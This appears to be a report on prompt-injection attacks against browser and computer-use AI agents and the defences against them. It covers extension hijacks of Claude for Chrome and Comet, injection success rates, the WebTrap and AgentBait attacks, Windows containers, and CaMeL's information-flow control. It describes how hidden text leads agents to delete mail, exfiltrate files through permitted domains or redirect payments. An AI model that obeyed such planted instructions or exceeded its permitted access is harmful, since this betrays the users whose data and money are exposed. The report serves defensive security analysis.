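| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots, copy browser profile data | Fixed in January 2026; paid $7,000 |
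| Comet | Control the agent, read files, take screenshots, copy profile data and browsing history | Paid $7,000 |
| Edge | Control the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026; paid $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Paid $900 |
| Claude for Chrome | Control the agent | Paid $600 |

The Chrome finding is Glic Jack. The Hacker News notes that the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are not listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and rest on Forever Security's own account. All five were demonstrations, and the report mentions no real attacks.

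*Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) calls the technique "Prompt Forcing". The extension writes the whole request, and the agent receives it through the same channel as real requests, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker's text competes with the user's request. In one demonstration, the agent summarised the user's emails and sent them to the attacker. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages won't prevent this attack, and a critic that compares actions with the user's goal wouldn't either if the extension can also supply that goal.

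The Edge flaw scored 4.2 out of 10 for severity, compared with 8.8 for Chrome's. STAR Labs (2026) lists the Edge flaw as a moderate information leak with no known exploits. What an extension could already do may help explain the gap. An extension with permission to change every page can already read Alice's email when she opens it, so controlling an agent on the same websites may add fairly little. Access to her files and camera adds much more, because ordinary extensions don't have it.

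Trent advises people to update their browsers and remove extensions they have not checked. Companies can also use Chrome's management tools to control which permissions their employees' extensions have. Browser makers can fix the problem by stopping extensions from altering any page that can send commands to the agent.

Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published in November 2026, describes a further attack, in which an extension that controlled the Claude website could run programs on the user's computer. The extension used Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Anthropic's desktop app, whose agent can run commands. The extension could also approve the agent's permission requests in the user's place, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026).

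A malicious extension could also run code on other computers that used the same Claude account. For example, an extension in Alice's home browser could run code on her office laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman objects that other Claude features, including Remote Control for Claude Code, still let an agent on someone's computer be controlled from the web.

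## Claude for Chrome and how often injected instructions succeed

Parker gave no attack success rates for Google's defences, but Anthropic has published them for Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, since August 2025. In the first test of the extension, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. A year later, Anthropic reported a 0% success rate against several models with all their safeguards on. The agent became harder to attack, but Anthropic also changed the attacks and how it counted successes, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the improvement.

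### The pilot of August 2025

Anthropic first offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company had tried 123 attack cases covering 29 scenarios. In one of them, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleaned up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first. Anthropic doesn't define a successful attack more precisely than this example.

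The new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Claude ran in an "autonomous mode" in both tests, so it did not ask for most of the approvals that the extension normally requested. A user who read those requests might have stopped some of the attacks.

Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields or in a tab's title. The safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. But Anthropic had developed the safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would stop attacks it had not thought of.

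Some of the safeguards were permissions that let users choose which websites Claude could use and made Claude ask before it published or bought something or shared personal data. Anthropic also blocked Claude from whole categories of website, including financial services. If ordinary code enforces such a block, it is deterministic, so an injection cannot make Claude open a blocked bank's website and transfer money. The block does not protect the user's email, which Claude needed for many of the tasks Anthropic had in mind.

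Anthropic's other safeguards were probabilistic. It rewrote Claude's standing instructions on sensitive data and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it made sense to release such an agent without complete protection.

### Better safeguards in November 2025

Anthropic published new figures when it released Claude Opus 4.5. This time an automated attacker tried and combined injection techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, because an agent sometimes finishes a task without opening the page that contains the injection. Each figure in the table comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

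| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the success rate of injected instructions by at least 80% for every model, including the older ones, so most of the improvement came from the software around the model. Classifiers scanned all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When they found a likely attack, the software intervened to change how Claude behaved.

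Opus 4.5 was also more resistant to injections on its own. Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning, showing it injections in simulated web pages and rewarding it for recognising them and refusing to comply. The company rounded the final attack success rate to 1% and wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk".

### A harder test in 2026

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the old test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without probes (Anthropic's name for its detectors) or other classifiers. The test had become too easy by the summer of 2026, so Anthropic replaced it with one that used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a product to find its weaknesses.

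Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 through the new test. The attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against the model alone and 16.7% with the best safeguards from November 2025. Against the old attacks, safeguards from the same month had reduced the success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the November safeguards seem to have mostly stopped the kinds of attack that Anthropic already knew about.

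Anthropic gives more detail in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests. The browser test had 129 scenarios, none of which Anthropic used in training, and the attacker had ten attempts at each. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model would always see the attack, and a program checked whether the injection had succeeded. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent that can use the browser. The table shows the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

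| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Probes inspect what Claude reads, and a classifier then checks Claude's next action against the user's request. If Alice asks Claude to draft replies to her emails and Claude instead tries to forward her mailbox to a stranger, the classifier should block the action even if the probes missed the injected instruction.

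Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. Independence is a reasonable aim, but the results don't prove that the layers achieve it. The classifier resembles Google's User Alignment Critic, except that Google keeps web pages away from its critic. Anthropic tells users that its automated check has access to the latest screenshot, which can help the classifier interpret an action but may also contain the attacker's text.

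The same safeguards now let Claude act with less supervision. In the released extension, Claude automatically approves actions it considers safe, although users can turn this off. The number of successful attacks may therefore not fall even if the success rate does, because people will use the agent for more tasks and watch it less closely. In its announcement, Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, which would show how much the protection interferes with legitimate tasks.

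### Which of the figures are comparable

The fairest comparisons are within a single test. The pilot's 23.6% and 11.2% come from the same attack cases, so the difference reflects the safeguards. The November and July tables each compare four models against a single attacker.

Comparisons between dates are much weaker. The later tests used harder attacks than the pilot and counted repeated attempts rather than attack cases, so Opus 4.8's higher rate in 2026 (31.5%, against 23.6% in the pilot) doesn't show that the newer model was easier to fool. The best evidence of progress is Anthropic's retest, in which the rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5, both without safeguards.

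The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 show that resistance to injections did not change steadily between those two models. More capable models are not automatically harder to fool, since Sonnet 5 was the most resistant in the browser test. A model can also do well in one setting and poorly in another. With extended thinking but no safeguards, Mythos 5 followed 0.45% of injections in a coding test, 0.82% when it operated a computer through its screen, and 29.7% in the browser. The three tests used different attacks, so these results don't prove that browsing itself caused the difference. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more resistant in the coding test but less resistant in the browser.

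The Opus 5 system card also compares models from several companies on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. These figures are not comparable with the per-attempt rates in the browser table.

Newer Claude models seem to have kept or extended the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. In October, Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported a similar improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5.

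### What zero successes can show

Opus 5 with auto mode withstood all 1,290 attempts (129 scenarios with ten attempts each), but the test can't rule out a real success rate of about one in 400. If the attempts were independent and the real rate were 0.23%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

Ten attempts at the same scenario also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than one attempt at each of ten different scenarios. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The same calculation, applied to scenarios instead of attempts, gives an upper limit of about 2.3% of similar scenarios that could be vulnerable without the test revealing it. Both calculations assume that real attacks resemble those in the test, and this assumption is the least certain part of the estimate.

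Fable 5 did slightly worse, with 0.3% of attacks succeeding despite the probes and the classifier. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. No attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, though *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The gap may be due to chance or the test settings.

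### How a small risk grows with repetition

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if *p* is 1%, and about a 10% chance if *p* is 0.1%.

Some published tests report both the success rate per attempt and the share of attacks that succeeded at least once, so they can be used to check this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives both figures from a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The other figures in the table come from the Opus 5 system card. All the computer-use and browser results are for models with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

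| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 9% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

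The formula overestimates the risk every time, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If nine of ten web pages never fool the agent and one fools it 10% of the time, the average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each page, that page has almost certainly fooled the agent at least once and the others never have, so the measured share is 10%, while the formula predicts 63%. If attempts within each scenario are independent, differences between scenarios can only lower the measured share below the prediction.

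In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of the 2,800 injection attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The average success rate of 0.54% therefore probably understates the risk for users whose tasks resemble that scenario and overstates it for those whose tasks resemble the other 13.

Repeated attempts can also be more dangerous than the formula implies, because attackers learn from failures. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failed attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 43%, compared with about 10% if it had stayed at 1%. But a company that notices the first few attempts can block the attacker before the rest.

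Safeguards offer limited protection against an attacker who can make many attempts. For Opus 4.6, they reduced the chance of a successful attack within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays prewritten attacks. It takes few resources to run and every model faces the same attacks, but a developer can train a model to resist them without making it much safer against new ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence.

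In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites this work in the Opus 5 system card and warns that fixed sets of attacks can create "a false sense of security".

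Attackers adapt to different degrees, however. The attacker in the November 2025 test adapted only by trying and combining known techniques. In the coding test for Opus 5, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned by attacking earlier models and then used what it had learned on Opus 5. An attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often than the reported 0.56%. Anthropic also calls its browser test adaptive, but it is unclear how much the red-teamers revised their attacks for each new model.

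Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life because the attacker can optimise against the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. A real attacker doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This is fair for attacks on a particular person, but as with Comet, an attacker can practise on their own copy of the agent first.

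Anthropic adds each attack that succeeds against a current model to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. This should steadily remove known weaknesses. But a test becomes less informative as models and safeguards are trained against attacks like those in it, so Anthropic will have to keep replacing its tests, as it did in 2026.

### WebTrap and AgentBait

Outside researchers have tried attacks other than simply telling the agent to abandon the user's task. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed the attack in *WebTrap* to make the agent carry out the attacker's task and then finish the user's, so that the user would notice nothing.

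The attack uses three pieces of text placed along the agent's route through a website. Suppose Alice asks her agent to find an answer several pages deep in a site that other users can edit. The first text looks like a hint about where to go next. The second is a claim that the agent must complete another task before it can continue. The third is a request to carry out the harmful action and then return to Alice's question. The agent has no obvious reason to reject the first text, because it does not mention the harmful action.

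The researchers tested WebTrap mainly on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a Chinese model. On the longest tasks where the attacker's goal involved GitLab, a site for storing code, the attack succeeded 67% of the time, and the agent completed 75% of users' tasks. The best of six older attacks succeeded 58% of the time, but the agent completed only 42% of users' tasks. The agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 48% of runs with WebTrap, compared with at most 17% with the older attacks.

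In WebTrap, the attacker wrote all three texts in advance, without knowing Alice's exact request or which model she used, and could not adapt while the agent worked. In other respects the test favoured the attacker. The researchers simplified the pages where the harmful action took place, so that an agent would not seem safe just because it couldn't work the controls. The test was also small, so each GitLab task counted for about four percentage points.

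The results matter most for defences that rely on Alice noticing a problem, because she has little reason to check what the agent did if it comes back with the right answer. Defences that clearly weakened WebTrap also made the agent fail more of its ordinary tasks. The researchers found that the longer an agent navigated, the more likely it was to stay on its current path and the worse it was at judging whether that path was correct.

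Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, attacked browser agents with tricks that criminals use on people. They built web pages with fake identity checks, urgent deadlines and promises of prizes. One page had a customer survey that offered entry to a prize draw and asked for a bank card number. They tested five open-source systems for building browser agents: Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, LiteWebAgent and SeeAct. The attacks, which they call AgentBait, succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time with certain methods, such as forging a trusted identity.

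All five systems ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the 67.5% is weak evidence about current models. This kind of attack is still relevant because a request for a card number in a survey looks like part of the user's task. Wu and colleagues built a module that checks whether a page fits the information the agent already has and whether the next action fits the user's goal. It reduced attack success rates by up to 78.1% on average and made the agents 7.7% slower. Anthropic's action classifier similarly compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

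Neither group tested Claude for Chrome, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's rates.

### Injections on real websites

Test results show how often an agent follows an injection it encounters. Estimating how many people an attack will harm also requires knowing how often agents encounter injections. If one browsing task in 1,000 involved an injection and 1% of those injections worked, an attack would succeed in one task in 100,000, or ten times a day on a service that handled a million tasks a day.

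The first of those numbers is poorly known. The 58,000 pages in Perplexity's BrowseSafe++ collection don't show what share of all web pages contain injections, because an automatic filter selected most of the candidates. Anthropic also adds attacks found through real-world monitoring to its library, but in its 2026 announcement it didn't give a count or say whether any of them harmed a customer.

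An average over all browsing would also understate the risk to someone an attacker has targeted. If Alice regularly asks Claude to answer her email, the attacker can email her, and Claude will probably read the message.

### The forged click

In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome that no injection test would have measured. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks on them, but it did not check whether a click came from a person (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another extension in the same browser could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

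Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently. As in the BragJack attacks, the attacker had to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser.

As in those attacks, Claude received what looked like a genuine request from its user, so the probes and the action classifier would have had nothing suspicious to detect.

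Constantin says this attack and three others from the same month share one flaw. But the forged click has a much simpler fix than prompt injection. Browsers already mark whether an event came from the user or a script, so the extension's code can check this and ignore forged clicks, whichever Claude model it uses.

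## Windows agent accounts and execution containers, which limit what an agent can reach

Detectors and model training make a prompt injection less likely to succeed. Since late 2025 Microsoft has also been building features into Windows that limit what an agent can reach after an injection succeeds. The first was the agent workspace, which gives an agent its own user account and desktop. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), released in October 2026, can confine an agent, or just the code it runs, to particular folders and network addresses. Windows enforces both, so they are deterministic defences.

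### A second user on the same PC

Microsoft announced the workspace in October 2025 together with Copilot Actions, a computer-use agent that works with the apps and files on a PC. Alice might ask it to sort a folder of photos, and it would click and type in the background while she carried on with her own work. Both features began reaching Windows Insiders in November.

In the dispute over Recall, Microsoft argued that a program running as Alice already has her privileges. An agent in the workspace runs under a different account, so Windows can apply different rules to it. The account has no administrator rights. Alice can share a folder with it much as she would with a relative who uses the same computer, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Each agent has its own permissions, so access she gives to one does not extend to another.

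The agent also works in its own Windows session, with a separate desktop. It can open a spreadsheet without taking over Alice's mouse, and it sees little of what she is doing on her own desktop. Microsoft chose this design partly because it uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer in software. Because Windows treats the agent as another user, early testers who shut down a PC while Copilot Actions was active could get a warning that someone else was still using it.

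Microsoft promised to apply its usual rules for fixing security flaws to the boundaries on which it built the workspace. It should therefore treat an agent's escape into Alice's account as a vulnerability. Microsoft refused to treat Hagenah's attack on Recall, which stayed within a single account, as one.

### What the agent can open

An agent in the workspace can request access to six of Alice's personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. It can't open most of her other personal files, including those in the folder where browsers normally keep cookies and saved passwords. It can open folders that every account on the PC can read, and it can use any app installed for all users. Alice can keep an app away from the agent by installing it only for her own account.

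At first, switching the feature on gave agents read and write access to the six folders. A later preview version added a setting for each agent, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes. Alice can choose to always allow access, never allow it, or have Windows ask her every time, which is the default. The setting covers all six folders together, so she cannot use it to share Documents but withhold Pictures.

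One of Microsoft's stated goals is for users to approve every request for their data and every action an agent takes. The "Always allow" option doesn't meet that goal. Asking every time comes closer, but it risks approval fatigue.

Write access is risky even when the agent has a separate account. A manipulated agent could delete or alter Alice's documents. It could also save a malicious program in her Downloads folder. The program would at first have only the agent's limited privileges, but if Alice later opened it, it would run with hers.

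The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which does so for everyone who uses the PC. A parent who turned it on to try Copilot Actions on a family computer would also make agent accounts available to the children, though turning the feature on does not itself start an agent.

### Logs, signatures and a warning

Users can watch Copilot Actions work and take over, and it may ask for approval before an important step. Microsoft's principles also require agents to keep logs of what they do, which Windows should be able to check against a record that reveals tampering. Because the agent has its own account, such a record can distinguish its actions from Alice's, which would help her show that the agent had sent an email or deleted a file. The record would help less with the problem Chinese banks had with the Doubao phone, because a bank's website receives the same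 login whether Alice or the agent is using the browser.

Agents that integrate with Windows must be digitally signed by a trusted source, so that Microsoft can block a malicious one. A signature does not protect against malicious documents that a legitimate agent reads.

Microsoft warns in its guide that cross-prompt injection could lead to "unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation". It recommends that people understand the security implications before they enable an agent. This leaves administrators to weigh a risk that even the makers of these agents struggle to measure.

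### Connectors and the On-Device Registry

Agents in Windows can also use agent connectors, which are MCP servers that give them access to an app's data or a system tool. An agent that needs a file can request it through a connector instead of clicking through folders.

Developers list their connectors in the Windows On-Device Registry. Agents use the registry to find connectors, and users and administrators use it to control which agents may call them. A proxy, software that sits between the agent and the connector, authorises and records each call. The proxy is ordinary code, so text in a document can't make it skip the check. But if a user has authorised an agent to use a connector, the proxy will also pass on calls that an attacker's text causes the agent to make.

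A connector could undo the separation between accounts. If it ran with Alice's privileges, an agent that could not open her tax return could use the connector to open it, making the connector a confused deputy. In the preview from December 2025, Windows runs registered connectors inside the agent workspace by default and asks the user for permission before an agent can run them. This limits what a connector can reach on the PC, but Windows does not control what a connector's login to an online service allows it to do there.

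### Microsoft Execution Containers

Everything an agent runs under an account has the same access. With MXC, developers can set narrower limits, down to a single command. The developer lists the files and network destinations the work requires and specifies whether it needs the clipboard or the screen. MXC turns these requirements into restrictions that the operating system enforces. The restrictions can apply to a whole agent, a plugin, or only the code that a model has just written.

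The agent can't change this policy. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the October release, gives the example of a programming agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's code, and it may need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs. It might then change those settings because that seems the fastest way to finish, and break the site. A policy that makes the settings read-only prevents this. Containment therefore protects against an agent's own bad judgement as well as against attackers.

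MXC offers several kinds of isolation because stronger separation usually takes more time and memory. Process isolation, the lightest kind, runs a program on Alice's own desktop but blocks access to files and network addresses outside the policy. This suits programming agents, which run many short commands and would be slow if each command had to wait for a virtual machine to start.

Session isolation, like the agent workspace, gives the agent a separate account. It keeps the agent away from Alice's clipboard, keyboard input and open windows, so the agent can't type into her programs or show her a fake dialog box. The version that Microsoft planned to release first had no interactive desktop, so it was unsuitable for an agent that has to click through apps.

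Microsoft is also developing micro-virtual machines, small virtual machines that the hypervisor separates from the rest of the computer. A program under process isolation shares the Windows kernel with other programs, so a flaw in the kernel might let it escape. A program in a micro-virtual machine would normally have to get past the hypervisor as well. Models are getting better at hacking, including at escaping from sandboxes. This favours stronger isolation, because a barrier that would stop today's agent may not stop a later one.

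Companies can also move the agent off the employee's computer. Windows 365 for Agents, which was on general sale by June 2026, runs it on a cloud PC, a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft says this confines the damage from a compromised agent to a disposable machine. It does protect the files on the employee's laptop, but a compromised agent that has logged in to her mailbox from the cloud PC can still forward her email, and deleting the machine afterwards does not undo this.

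### From preview to release

In June 2026 Microsoft warned developers that the first version of MXC generated some policies that were too permissive, and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Windows, that version could not yet restrict a program to particular network hosts.

Microsoft released version 1.0 of MXC on 7 October. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) notes that the claims about enforcement are Microsoft's own and that a general release is not a security certification. Protection also varies with the operating system and the kind of container, so developers have to test the combination they use. They lose the sandbox's protection entirely if they leave audit mode, a diagnostic setting, switched on.

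Nobody seems to have published a bypass or an independent security test in the two months since, but the software is so new that this is weak evidence either way. The ReLeak attack on Copilot's code sandbox is a reason for caution.

### Which agents use MXC

According to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), agents that supported MXC by October included OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which developers use to confine agents that run continuously, also supported it. Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity were among those due to add support later.

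An agent can support MXC and still do much of its work outside the container. In August 2026, for example, the command-line version of GitHub Copilot sandboxed the commands that the model ran, but its built-in tools for reading and editing files worked outside the sandbox, as *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing* explains. Copilot's own code checked those file operations against the policy on a "best-effort" basis.

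Suppose the policy blocks access to a folder of passwords. If the model runs a command to open the folder, Windows blocks the command. If the model uses Copilot's file tool instead, the folder is protected only if Copilot's code checks the request correctly. Users would probably assume that the policy protects the folder equally in both cases.

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and code can run in containers. Running in the user's session lets the agent work with programs the user already has open, but other protections must limit what it does outside the containers.

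MXC was released without several of its management tools. Microsoft said only that companies would "soon" be able to control the containers through Intune, its service for managing employees' devices, and use Entra, its identity service, to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Micro-virtual machines were still experimental, and Microsoft had not yet delivered the MXC support for cloud PCs that it had planned in June.

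At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced further tools for finding and containing agents on employees' computers. One set of controls lets a security team restrict a suspicious agent without taking away the employee's access. This is possible only if the agent has a separate identity, because blocking an agent that uses the employee's identity would block the employee too. Some of the tools were still in preview, including a continuously updated view of the risk each agent poses.

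### A poisoned invoice

Suppose Alice runs a small business and keeps her invoices in a folder inside Documents. She asks an agent to enter this month's totals in a spreadsheet and upload the invoices to her online accounting service. One invoice, which arrived by email, contains hidden instructions to collect private files and send them to an attacker. Assume every probabilistic defence fails and the agent tries to obey.

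The damage then depends on where the agent runs. The table assumes that Alice has allowed the agent in the workspace to use her six folders but has not signed in to any other accounts there.

| Where the agent runs | What it could leak | Where it could send it |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary program in Alice's account | Almost anything she can open, including her email and her browser's saved logins | Almost any server |
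| In the agent workspace | Files in the six folders, and files open to all accounts on the PC | Almost any server |
| In a container limited to the invoice folder and the accounting service's domain | The invoices | Only that domain |

An agent with Alice's full access could take her browser's cookies, which the attacker might then use to get into her accounts long after the agent had finished. The agent could also read whatever was on her screen.

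The workspace protects the cookies and the screen. It protects her files less, because she is likely to keep her tax returns, bank statements and a scan of her passport in the six folders. The settings Microsoft describes for the preview cover folders, apps and connectors, but not which servers the agent may contact, so the agent could send all these files straight to the attacker.

In the container, Windows blocks the agent from opening the tax returns or connecting to the attacker's server. The agent could still leak anything already in the model's context, such as details from earlier chats, but only to the accounting service.

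To write a narrow policy, someone must know what the task needs. In this example, it needs one folder and one domain, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't know in advance what Alice will ask for. The developer can allow more than most tasks require, or let the agent request access while it works. Millward reports that agents using MXC will be able to explain that a permission is missing and ask the user or an administrator to act. A manipulated agent can do this too. For example, it might tell Alice that it needs the rest of Documents to match an invoice to a contract, and she would have little reason to doubt it.

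### When the permitted domain carries the data out

Limiting the agent to one domain keeps the invoices from the attacker only if the attacker can't receive data through that domain. Anyone, including the attacker, can open an account with Alice's accounting service. The hidden text could supply the login details for the attacker's account, and the agent would upload the invoices there instead of to Alice's account. The container would allow the upload because the data would go to the permitted domain.

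EchoLeak used a permitted Microsoft domain in much the same way, and the attack on Comet sent a login code out through Reddit. Large services for storing files, sharing code or sending messages are especially risky because they host the accounts of millions of strangers, and they are also the services agents most often need.

One remedy is to keep the login details outside the container. A proxy could add Alice's details to every request and reject requests containing any other login details, so that the agent could reach only her account. The attacker might still have the agent use the service's sharing feature to invite an outsider to view the invoices. The accounting service would then send the invoices from its own servers, where a container on Alice's PC has no effect.

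CodeReport Global makes a similar point about GitHub. A sandbox can control whether a program reaches the site, but it can't limit which changes the program's account may make there. A service has to set those limits, for example by issuing a login key that permits uploading invoices but not sharing them. If the service offers only full-access keys, Alice has to accept the risk or upload the invoices herself.

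She could also give the container no network access, which CodeReport Global recommends as the starting point. The agent could then fill in the spreadsheet but not upload anything. If its model runs on the maker's servers, some part of the agent outside the container must still send the invoices' text there. The text would then leave Alice's computer despite the container, and a flaw in the part outside the container could create another way to leak it.

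### Unwanted uses of permitted access

Now suppose the attacker wants to redirect a payment rather than steal data. The invoice looks like one from a regular supplier but contains a false bank account number. Alice has asked the agent to prepare a list of payments, so it has to read the invoice, and it copies the false number into the list. It uses only files in the permitted folder and contacts no unknown server. When Alice pays from the list, the money goes to the attacker.

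An execution container can't stop an agent from copying a false number into a list, because copying a real one requires the same access. Any policy strict enough to block the false number would also stop the agent from doing its job.

Microsoft's website example has the same limit. The policy protects the live server's settings, but the agent must be able to change the site's code. If a prompt injection leads the agent to add malicious code, the container allows it like any other edit, and the code may reach visitors when someone publishes the update.

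Containment therefore protects Alice best when a task needs little access. An agent that adds up invoices can work in one folder with no network access. An agent that answers her email needs to read the mailbox and send messages to people outside the company, which are the abilities an attacker would want. A container could protect the rest of her computer from that agent, but most of the risk to her email would remain.

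Limiting what the agent can reach is still useful, because a thief who gets a month's invoices has far less than one who gets the whole Documents folder and Alice's saved logins. But to keep the false account number out of a payment, software would have to track that the number came from an unverified invoice and restrict how the agent could use it.

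## CaMeL and information-flow control, defences that assume the model can be fooled

A Windows container can't stop an agent from copying a false account number out of an invoice it has to read. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that track where an agent's data came from and restrict what the agent does with it. The researchers assume that a model may do anything an attacker wants once it has read the attacker's text, so they rely on ordinary code to limit the consequences.

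### Two models with different privileges

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which is processed by a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary in a variable, a named container for a value. The privileged model can have the software display the variable without receiving its contents.

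If the email contains an instruction to forward Alice's mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write text into the variable. Alice might see a false summary, but the privileged model never receives the instruction.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection control-flow integrity. The attacker cannot change which actions the agent takes, their order, or the conditions for taking them, but may still influence the values those actions use, such as the recipient of an email.

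### How CaMeL sends a document

CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also checks those values. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to email Bob a document he wanted, and says his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

1. The privileged model sees only Alice's request and a list of tools. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it.
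2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and opens the notes.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a name.
4. The interpreter records that both values came from the notes. It also keeps track of who may read the document.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks its policy. The policy might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it.

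Suppose an attacker can edit the notes and adds an order to send Alice's contracts to a competitor. The order has no effect, because no line of the program sends contracts. The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The program would then run as planned, and with the two-model pattern alone, the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter blocks the email because the new recipient has no right to read the document.

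The same policy also stops the email if Bob is a new client who doesn't have access yet. Alice then has to approve the address herself.

In 2025 tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as managing email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. These results apply to agents that call well-defined functions, not to agents that click through websites.

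Microsoft's FIDES applies similar controls but plans one step at a time, so it can adapt as it works. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), it hides selected information from the planning model and uses taint tracking, which marks anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted. It also lost a modest amount of usefulness on AgentDojo.

### False facts without orders

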